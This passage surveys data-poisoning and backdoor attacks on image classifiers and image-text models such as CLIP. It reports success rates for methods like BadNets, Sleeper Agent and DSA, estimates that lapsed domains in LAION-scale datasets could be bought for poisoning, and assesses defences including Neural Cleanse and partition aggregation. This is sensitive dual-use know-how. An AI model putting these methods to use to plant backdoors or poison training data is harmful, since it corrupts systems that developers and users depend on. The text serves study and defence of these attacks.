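Knowing the architecture without the weights helps an attacker very little in fine-tuning. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the benchmark's CIFAR-10 poison on another ResNet-18 with different weights. Bullseye Polytope's poison was evidently fitted to the original weights, since its success rate fell from 85% to 10%, close to the 6% to 9% it achieved against four other architectures.

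An attacker can recover some of the lost success rate by using more surrogate models and more poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images, a share few attackers could manage, and feature collision succeeded in 17% of black-box attacks with one surrogate and in 69% with several.

The surrogates' training data also matters. Aghakhani and colleagues attacked eight networks using 18 surrogates trained on the same images as the victims, with a perturbation budget of about 25 levels out of 255. With five poisoned images among 500 fine-tuning images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded over 40% of the time. The success rate fell to 20–25% when the surrogates were trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, although the networks in that test had also learned from half as many images.

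Knowledge of the architecture matters more when the victim trains from scratch. Geiping and colleagues crafted poison on a ResNet-18 and tested it under the benchmark's CIFAR-10 conditions. It succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 networks, 36% of MobileNetV2 networks and 8% of VGG11 networks. Crafting the poison on two networks of each type raised these rates to 49%, 38% and 35%. An attacker who can guess a few likely architectures therefore doesn't need to know which one the developer will choose.

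### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, once for each of the nine wrong labels. The attacker knew the clean training data, the architecture and the training method, and poisoned 1% of the training images. For each of the 900 attacks, the researchers trained eight ResNet-18 victim models from different random weights.

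The mean success rate was 78.94%. Of the attacks, 58.67% succeeded on all eight victims and 17.44% succeeded on fewer than 40% of them. The mean is much higher than the 45% that gradient matching achieved on ResNet-18 in the benchmark, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the benchmark drew its targets from all classes and trained for 200 passes instead of 40.

To predict which images are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues measured how reliably clean models learn them. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for an image over M training runs and the N passes in each run:

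EPA = (1/MN) × Σ_m Σ_n [1 if run m labels the image correctly after pass n, otherwise 0]

The EPA values for CIFAR-10 come from 100 runs of 40 passes each, which gives 4,000 checks per image. An image that the models classified correctly in 3,800 of those checks has an EPA of 0.95.

Gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of attacks on the 50 plane images with the highest EPA and in 93.83% of attacks on the 50 with the lowest. Clean models already misclassify some low-EPA images, which may inflate the second figure. A fine-tuning experiment avoided this problem by using only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. In that experiment, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 49.8% of attacks on high-EPA images and 94.7% of attacks on low-EPA ones.

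A network's final confidence in an image does not show how easy that image is to attack. Xu and colleagues selected lower-EPA planes that the finished network classified correctly with over 98% confidence. Attacks aimed at the label "bird" succeeded 90.5% of the time on these planes, compared with 46.8% for the high-EPA group, although confidence was almost 100% in both groups.

EPA separates the extremes well but is a weak predictor for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was only −0.144. Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For birds, the average success rate ranged from 60% for the hardest label to 84% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure the smallest single gradient step that would make a clean network give the target a particular wrong label. They also adapt the poisoning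 threshold from research on Gradient Canceling to estimate how much poison that label requires. Both measures usually identify the easier label.

The difference between easy and hard targets grows as the attacker poisons fewer images. The table shows success rates for CIFAR-10 images of dogs, which are generally easy to attack.

| Poisoned share | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
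| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

At 0.1%, the attacker alters only 50 images. More poison does not always raise the success rate on hard targets. In a separate test on ten high-EPA images, the rate rose from 63.8% with 1% poison to 77.5% with 2%, then fell to 72.5% with 5%.

On TinyImageNet, EPA failed to predict which images were hard to attack. With 0.05% poison and a VGG-16 victim, gradient matching aimed at one wrong label succeeded in 65.6% of attacks on high-EPA images, 84.4% on medium-EPA images and 25.0% on low-EPA images. Low-EPA images were also the hardest to attack with another wrong label. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since 500 training images per class may be too few for the models' predictions to follow a stable pattern. They also used only eight training runs to compute EPA on this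 dataset, so the measure was noisier than on CIFAR-10.

### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

The poisoned images keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged, so the network still learns the right classes from them. Its predictions change mainly around the target. In Shafahi and colleagues' test with dogs and fish, accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 test images, including the target. When Aghakhani and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images from three to ten, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 57.75%, but clean accuracy fell only from 91.92% to 91.60%.

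A developer therefore cannot detect the attack by measuring accuracy on a clean test set, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Searching the training images for poison can work in fine-tuning. One filter, Deep k-NN, removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on 500 fine-tuning images, five of them made with Bullseye Polytope. With k = 10, the filter removed nearly all the poisoned images and reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% to zero, but it also removed about 21 clean images. With ten poisoned images and the same k, 26.5% of attacks still succeeded, and stopping nearly all of them required a k of about 22. The attacker in these tests did not try to evade the filter.

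Filters of this kind do little against gradient matching when the victim trains from scratch. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of the poisoned images were spread out like those of clean images, so filtering was only slightly better than guessing. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any one image, reduced the attack's success. But getting the success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 also lowered clean accuracy by over 20 points.

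Xu and colleagues suggest that developers instead find the images that are easiest to attack and check their predictions by hand or against several other models. Because the correlation is weak for randomly chosen planes, a ranking by EPA would miss many vulnerable images. Developers can also only rank images they already have, and the attacker's target may not be among them.

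## Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor attack makes a classifier respond to a trigger, such as a small sticker, that the attacker can later add to many different images, whereas targeted poisoning affects one chosen test image. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that started most research on backdoors, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020).

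### One stop sign, in training and on the street

Gu and colleagues attacked a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. A single photograph shows how the attack works:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and a target class, "speed limit".
2. They copy a training photograph of a stop sign, paste the square onto the sign, label the copy "speed limit" and add it to the training set. They do the same with other photographs.
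3. The victim trains the network. The original photograph has the label "stop" and the copy has the label "speed limit", but the two differ only in the yellow square. The network can fit both labels only by using the square as a cue.
4. At test time, the attacker sticks a Post-it note on a real stop sign.

When the researchers put the square on a stop sign near their office, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On test photographs, it gave that label to 90.3% of stop signs with the square. In a second attack, which used random wrong labels, the backdoored network classified 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. A clean network classified 82.0% correctly, so the square alone does not explain such errors.

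A backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner of the image and tried all 90 ways of making a classifier mistake one digit for another. In every case, the classifier gave at least 99.91% of the triggered digits the attacker's label, and its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

In the sign network, some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger square was present. These neurons remained when the researchers kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but 61.6% of signs with the square. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20 before the retraining lowered these figures to 68.3% and 45.1%.

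An attacker who can only poison data cannot edit the weights like that. In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network on the victim's behalf and can adjust settings such as the learning rate. Later experiments show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with less control. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) put a BadNets patch on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and did not change the training procedure, and the attack succeeded 99.97% of the time.

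### Hiding the poison

A BadNets attacker must control the labels of the poisoned images but needs no knowledge of the network. But the poison is easy to spot, because anyone who looks at the copied photograph will see a yellow square and a stop sign with the wrong label.

Blended triggers are less visible. The attacker mixes a pattern p faintly into the whole image, so that each pixel value x becomes

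(1 − α) × x + α × p

Blending in a white pattern (255) at α = 10% raises a pixel value of 100 to about 116. The poisoned image still has the wrong label, so a careful reviewer can find it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* points out that an invisible trigger resembles added noise, so some countermeasures to adversarial examples may work against it. Invisible triggers are also harder to use at test time, because the attacker has to change many pixel values instead of attaching a sticker.

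Clean-label backdoors work with correctly labelled images. Pasting the yellow square onto correctly labelled speed-limit signs would achieve little, because the network can already recognise those signs without it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, therefore makes each image harder to classify before adding the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes doing this either by using an image generator to blend the image partly into another or by running an evasion attack on it. People still see the correct class, but the network has to rely more on the trigger.

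The evasion version requires a surrogate network but not the victim's weights. The trigger is still in the training images, though a fainter trigger changes the corners by only 16 brightness levels. A defender could inspect the training images with the highest loss, since wrong labels are hard to fit. When Turner and colleagues tested this, most of the images it picked out were clean, and even the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss appeared correctly labeled.

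Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training set altogether. They adapted feature collision, which earlier attackers had used against single test images. Let s be an image of the class that the attacker wants misclassified, with the trigger pasted on, and let b be an ordinary image of the target class. With φ again standing for an image's features, the poisoned image z solves

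minimise ‖φ(z) − φ(s)‖₂², with z within an L-infinity distance of ε from b

Saha and colleagues drew new source images and trigger positions at every step and moved each poisoned image in feature space towards the nearest source image carrying the trigger, so that the attack would work on unseen images.

They tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and retrained its last layer to separate two ImageNet classes. The training set had 800 clean images of each class and 100 poisoned ones, with ε set to 16 levels out of 255. A trigger covering less than 2% of the image reduced accuracy from 98% to 40%. The attacker does not need to control the labels but must know which pre-trained network the victim will use.

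*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by using gradient matching, which had worked for targeted poisoning of networks trained from scratch. The attacker alters the poisoned images so that their gradient matches the one that would teach the network to give the attacker's label to images with the patch, averaged over many images of the source class. The attacker chooses the images with the largest gradients to poison and periodically retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data, so that it stays closer to the network the victim will train. On CIFAR-10, this selection and retraining together raised the success rate from 33.95% to 85.27%.

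That result is for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights. Poison crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded only 29.10% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 31.96% on VGG11. Crafting it on several surrogate models, none with the victim's architecture, raised these rates to 42.40% and 55.28%. The attack also depends on fairly large changes to the poisoned images. When Souri and colleagues halved the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 8/255, the success rate fell from 85.27% to 37.32%.

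### A different trigger for every image

A fixed trigger gives a defender one pattern to look for. Some newer attacks instead compute a different change for each image. SSBA does this with steganography, which hides data inside a picture. DSA, a density-aware attack that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, trains a small network to produce the changes, each limited to 4/255. To use DSA, an attacker needs clean images, a surrogate classifier and control over the labels of the poisoned images.

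DSA moves triggered images into regions of the space of possible images where clean ones are rare. Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered images there, and ρ the poisoned share. If m(x) is the probability that a clean image at x belongs to the target class, an ideal classifier trained on the mixture gives that class the probability

[(1 − ρ) × p(x) × m(x) + ρ × q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) × p(x) + ρ × q(x)]

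Suppose that 1% of the training set is poisoned and no clean image at x belongs to the target class. If the triggered and clean distributions have equal density at x, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1%. If the triggered distribution is 1,000 times denser there, the probability is 91%. Separating triggered images from clean ones also protects clean accuracy, because few triggered images then lie near clean ones.

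The placement is meant to defeat fine-tuning on clean images, a common way to remove a backdoor. Clean images rarely fall in the regions where the backdoor operates, so fine-tuning has little effect there.

### Why clean accuracy is the wrong alarm

A clean test set contains no triggers, so testing on it does not reveal how the network classifies images that contain one. In the table, "before" is the clean accuracy of a model trained without poison, and "after" is the poisoned model's clean accuracy. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results come from Khan and Abusaqer, the Sleeper Agent results from Souri and colleagues, and the results for the other attacks from Wang and colleagues, who did not report the accuracy of an unpoisoned model.

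| Attack | Data and model | Poisoned share | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 3 × 3 square, changed labels | MNIST, logistic regression | 5% | 90.05% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| White 3 × 3 square, changed labels | MNIST, random forest | 5% | 94.75% | 94.80% | 100% |
| White 3 × 3 square, changed labels | Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 20% | 76.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
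| BadNets | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | – | 91.96% | 100% |
| Blended | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | – | 90.87% | 97.38% |
| SSBA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | – | 91.20% | 84.08% |
| DSA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | – | 90.58% | 100% |
| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 92.31% | 92.16% | 85.27% |
| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.1% | 92.34% | 92.33% | 24.71% |
| Sleeper Agent | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 69.76% | 67.84% | 44.00% |

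The success rate for Sleeper Agent is calculated over triggered images from one source class, while the rates for the other attacks are calculated over triggered images from every class except the target.

Random wrong labels reduce clean accuracy far more than a backdoor does. In the same single-seed tests, a backdoor in 20% of the MNIST training images lowered logistic regression's clean accuracy by 0.25 points, compared with 7.05 points for random labels. In the backdoor attack, every mislabeled image contains the white square, so the model can fit the wrong labels without changing how it classifies ordinary digits.

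Accuracy on triggered images shows the damage from a backdoor, but a developer cannot measure it without knowing the trigger. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the Sleeper Agent network classified 91.50% of source-class images correctly without the patch and 12.96% with it.

Checking accuracy on each class separately may give a hint of a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by less than four points.

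### Patch size and pattern

Larger patches make backdoors more effective, so comparing two attacks is misleading if their patches differ in size. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested patches covering about 0.9%, 2.4% and 6.3% of each CIFAR-10 image while keeping each attack's original test conditions.

| Attack | 3 × 3 patch | 5 × 5 patch | 8 × 8 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 97% | 100% |
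| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% |

The original papers used a 3 × 3 patch for the clean-label attack and an 8 × 8 patch for the hidden-trigger attack. At those sizes, the success rates are 86% and 69%, but when both attacks use 3 × 3 patches, the hidden-trigger rate is only 20%. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore fixed the patch size at 5 × 5 in their benchmark.

The pattern on the patch also affects an attack's success. The clean-label attack's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when the researchers replaced its patch with the hidden-trigger pattern at the same size. The benchmark lets attackers choose any 5 × 5 pattern, so a poor choice could still make an attack look weak.

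Both attacks are also sensitive to how the victim trains. When the victim normalised the images and randomly cropped and flipped them, the clean-label attack succeeded 1% of the time and the hidden-trigger attack 11%. Souri and colleagues compared both attacks with Sleeper Agent on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The average success rate over three architectures was 3.66% for the clean-label attack, 4.09% for the hidden-trigger attack and 80.47% for Sleeper Agent.

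### Searching for poisoned images

Spectral signatures, a defence from 2018, looks for training images that differ from the rest of their class in the same way. Like Sever, the filter tested against Gradient Canceling, it finds the direction of greatest variation, but it uses the network's features within each class instead of the gradients. The developer then removes the images it flags and trains a new network on the rest.

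If a fraction *a* of the images in a class is poisoned, and the trigger moves those images a distance *d* along one direction, the variance in that direction increases by *a*(1 − *a*)*d*². With 5% of the images poisoned and a distance of 10, the increase is 4.75. If the variance is otherwise about 1 in every direction, the poisoned images stand out clearly. At a distance of 2, the increase is only 0.19, which ordinary differences between the images can easily hide.

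Hidden triggers weaken this defence because the poisoned images do not contain the trigger pattern. Saha and colleagues found that the defence missed most of their poisoned images. Souri and colleagues tested it and several other defences against Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.16% |
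| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Noisy gradients (differential privacy) | 13.14% | 70.00% |
| Mixing training images together | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| STRIP | 62.68% | 92.23% |

Activation clustering groups the training images by the network's internal responses and looks for unusual groups. STRIP lays other pictures over each incoming image after deployment. If the predictions hardly vary, a trigger is probably controlling them, so STRIP rejects the image. Spectral signatures gave the best balance between stopping attacks and preserving clean accuracy in this comparison, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded. The two defences that stopped more attacks lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points.

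### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, examines the finished network instead of the training data. For each class t, it searches for a small patch that would make the network assign that class to any image:

minimise over M and p: average loss(f_w((1 − M)·x + M·p), t) + λ × size of M

The mask M sets where the patch goes, and p is its pattern. Turning every image into a "speed limit" normally takes a large patch, but in a backdoored network a small one like the yellow square is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore flags a class whose reconstructed patch is unusually small. Each class's score is the distance between its patch size and the median, divided by 1.48 times the typical distance. If the median size is 100 pixels, the typical distance is 10 and one class's patch is only 20 pixels, that class scores 5.4, above the usual threshold of 2.

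Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored class in any of Souri and colleagues' experiments with Sleeper Agent, although the attack uses a fixed patch at test time. One likely reason is that the patch only has to work on images from one source class, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on images from all classes. DSA also stayed below the detection threshold on three datasets. Its triggers differ from image to image, so there is no common small patch to reconstruct.

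### The density-aware attack against recent defences

A search for poison or triggers can fail, so a developer may try to remove any backdoor by fine-tuning the network on a small set of trusted images. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of this, using a trusted set 2% the size of the training set. FE-tuning retrains part of the network, FT-init resets the last layer before fine-tuning, and feature shift tuning (FST) is meant to move the network's features away from those it learned from the poison. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 1% poison. WaveAttack, from 2024, hides its trigger in an image's fine detail.

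| Attack | No defence | FE-tuning | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.37% | 5.02% | 0.03% |
| Blended | 97.38% | 9.63% | 57.35% | 0.67% |
| SSBA | 84.08% | 5.28% | 18.74% | 0.21% |
| WaveAttack | 99.81% | 1.29% | 16.17% | 8.58% |
| DSA | 100% | 62.39% | 99.98% | 79.37% |

FST nearly eliminated the older backdoors but left DSA mostly intact and lowered the DSA network's clean accuracy from 90.58% to 87.08%. Pruning, which removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, also failed. One pruning method detected almost nothing to remove from the DSA network, and another reduced the attack's success only after removing so many filters that clean accuracy also collapsed.

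The paper overstates DSA's lead. The abstract lists DSA's success rate after fine-tuning as 50 to 85 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competitor. In the paper's results, DSA's lead under FST ranges from about 30 points on TinyImageNet to nearly 100 on MNIST. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, SSBA with a 5% poisoning rate beat DSA under both FE-tuning and FT-init. Several GTSRB entries exactly repeat CIFAR-10 entries, so the GTSRB results may contain errors.

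Wang and colleagues also conclude that detection fails to neutralise DSA. However, SampDetox, a 2024 defence that tries to clean suspicious images, reduced DSA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.97%, with 90.27% clean accuracy. That was the highest success rate among the seven attacks tested.

DSA's resistance to fine-tuning also depends on the attacker's surrogate classifier. On CIFAR-10, 78.68% of attacks survived FE-tuning when the surrogate was a convolutional network with 1.2 million weights, but only 12.87% did when it was one with 262,000. Without a defence, both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time. All these results come from DSA's designers, who tested no defence built to counter triggers placed where clean images are rare.

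## How much training data an attacker can reach, and what defences guarantee

In the poisoning experiments described so far, the researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. How an outside attacker could do this depends on where the developer gets training images.

The large collections of captioned images used to train models such as CLIP are the most exposed, because nobody checks them by hand. Their maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because of cost, privacy and copyright. By the time a developer downloads the images, some of the websites have new owners, who can put different images at the listed addresses but cannot change the captions.

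### The share of image datasets that was for sale

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) counted the images hosted on expired domains that anyone could buy. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face contain faces, and the other datasets pair images with captions.

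| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on lapsed domains | Share for sale at $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
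| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had poisoned CC-3M or LAION-400M in this way and found none.

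A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can prevent this kind of substitution. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original image, and the developer's download program discards any image that does not match. Six of the datasets in the study have since added hashes, and the most widely used download program can now check them. The check does not help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

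Strict checking also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

### Models trained on images and captions

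These shares are much smaller than the 1% common in CIFAR-10 experiments, but attacks on image-text models need far less poison. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on captioned web photographs and a few image-caption pairs of their own. For targeted poisoning, they paired the target image with captions describing the wrong class. Three such pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, or 0.0001%, made the model give the target the chosen ImageNet label 40% of the time. With 15 pairs among 15 million images from another collection, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

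A backdoor attack that added a patch to 300 images, or 0.01% of the dataset, succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy.

Training on a false image-caption pair can bring the two vectors together by moving either the image's vector or the caption's. This attacker needs the image's vector to move, so Carlini and Terzis used many different captions, which made it easier to move the image's vector than to move all of the captions' vectors.

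Earlier clean-label attacks needed about 1% of the training data, more than attacks in which the attacker controls the captions. Part of the difference probably comes from the attacker's ability to mislabel the target image itself.

In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues simulated an attacker with a $1,000 budget who could replace images in LAION-400M but not edit their captions. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the same number of replacements made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe over 90% of the time.

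The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes later attacks that optimise the trigger to influence the model's features directly. It argues that defences need to examine those features, because methods that look for wrong labels do not suit models trained without class labels.

### The share needed and the share within reach

The table compares these results with attacks from earlier sections.

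| Attack and data | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, image-text model, 3 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 0.0001% | 40% success |
| Targeted, image-text model, 400 million pairs, captions fixed (Carlini and colleagues) | 0.00025% | 60% success |
| Backdoor, image-text model, 3 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 0.01% | 50% success |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet (Geiping and colleagues) | 0.05% | 80% success |
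| Sleeper Agent backdoor, ImageNet (Souri and colleagues) | 0.05% | 44% success |
| Gradient Canceling, CIFAR-10 (Lu and colleagues) | 2.9% | Accuracy drop of 13.73 points |
| Adversarial poisoning, CIFAR-10 (Fowl and colleagues) | 100% | 6.25% accuracy left |

A buyer with $1,000 could have controlled the shares in the first three rows for every dataset in the earlier table. The ImageNet attacks need 0.05%, which could also have been bought in most of those datasets, but the attacker in those experiments could choose which images to alter, while a buyer gets only the images on lapsed domains.

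Lowering overall accuracy is much harder for such an outsider. Buying every lapsed domain, even if all had been for sale, would have given the attacker at most 1.51% of any of the captioned datasets, about half the share that Gradient Canceling used. The share exceeded 2.9% only in the three face collections. Attackers with other access, such as a contractor who supplies images, may control much more.

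### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Hash checks protect one route into the training set. Partition aggregation limits the damage whatever route the attacker used. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it as follows:

1. Assign every training image to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the image itself. (They add up its pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.)
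2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all k models classify the test image, and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If n₁ models vote for the leading class and n₂ for the runner-up, the result stays the same for up to

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions and removals, rounded down. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 models vote "dog", 200 vote "cat" and the rest vote for other classes. Each poisoned image can at worst turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote. After 250 such changes, both classes have 450 votes. The rule for breaking ties then decides, so the guarantee covers 250 changes if ties go to "dog" and 249 if they go to "cat".

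Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The guarantee in this example therefore covers about 125 altered images. It holds regardless of what the poisoned images look like or how much the attacker knows.

Certified accuracy here covers changes to the training set rather than the test image. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

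| Data | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

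With k parts, no guarantee can exceed k/2, so more parts allow larger guarantees, but each model then learns from fewer images. On MNIST, models trained on 20 images each are wrong half the time, yet their vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is too hard for this to work well. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half of the clean images, so certified accuracy never reaches 50%.

In the Gradient Canceling experiments, networks trained on undivided data had clean accuracies of 99.13% on MNIST and 94.95% on CIFAR-10. The vote's clean accuracy is about 3 to 6 points lower on MNIST and 25 points or more lower on CIFAR-10, although part of the gap comes from the older architecture that Levine and Feizi used. Gradient Canceling lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than 14 points, so a developer worried only about overall accuracy would lose more from this defence than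 from that attack.

The defence makes more sense against targeted poisoning, where one wrong answer may matter a lot. But a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered images, and the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch altered between 50 and 500. The vote may still resist larger attacks, but the guarantee does not cover them.

Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling against partition aggregation on MNIST at a poisoning ratio of 0.8%, which would be 480 images if added to the full training set of 60,000. With 3,000 parts, the guarantee for half of the test images holds for up to 509 changes, so no attack of that size could push accuracy below 50%. The test is useful for the remaining images, on which an attack could succeed.

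*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, because it holds for any test image, including one with a trigger. This assumes that the trigger would not fool the vote if the training data were clean, although an adversarial patch might.

Guarantees cover many more changed examples when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, this version had 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50% certified accuracy at 392 changed labels.

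Later work has tried to get stronger guarantees from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image to train several models instead of one, in a fixed pattern that gives larger guarantees. The guarantee calculated from the vote count is only a lower bound, because the calculation assumes that one bad label can change a model's vote to any class. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes the exact number of label changes that a prediction can withstand.

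Partition aggregation can also require a lot of computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) reports that certifying MNIST this way takes about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for its own method, in a test where the attacker could change only labels. Developers can train on the parts in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### The lethal dose conjecture

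The poor guarantees on CIFAR-10 could mean that partition aggregation is a weak defence or that the task is inherently easy to poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue for the second explanation. Suppose that the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean images to classify a given test image reliably. They conjecture that no method trained on N images can tolerate more than about

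N / n

poisoned ones, where "about" means up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove images. If N/n of the N images are poisoned, a random sample of n images contains one poisoned image on average, so a learner that needs n images can hardly avoid the poison.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some simplified tasks. In one, the learner can already sort images perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. It needs on the order of k labelled images, because with fewer it will probably not have seen an example from the group it is asked to label. An attacker can make the learner confuse two groups by swapping their labels, which takes changes to about 2N/k of the N training images. As k grows, the learner needs more images, and the share that the attacker must poison shrinks in proportion.

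They found the same relation when the inputs have nothing in common and the learner can only memorise them, and when the points in each class are normally distributed. Real photographs fit none of these descriptions, so the claim remains a conjecture for them.

If it is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer can divide N images into N/n parts of n images each. If the leading class beats the runner-up by a share Δ of the votes, the guarantee is

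(Δ / 2) × (N / n)

This is the conjectured limit multiplied by a constant. For example, if a method needs 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per model to achieve a lead of 40% of the votes, the developer can train 50 models and tolerate 10 changes. If it needed only 500 for the same lead, the developer could train 100 models and tolerate 20 changes.

Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by training the models on more varied modified copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as many images for similar accuracy, and the number of changes they could tolerate roughly doubled. On German traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as many images, and the number of changes they could tolerate more than tripled. Clean accuracy did not fall on either dataset.

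Partition aggregation and a defence based on nearest neighbours gave similar guarantees when both used the same hand-designed image features, which reduce the amount of training data needed. The nearest-neighbour defence had seemed to contradict the conjecture because it tolerated far more poison than partition aggregation when the required clean accuracy was low, but in that comparison only the nearest-neighbour defence used those features.

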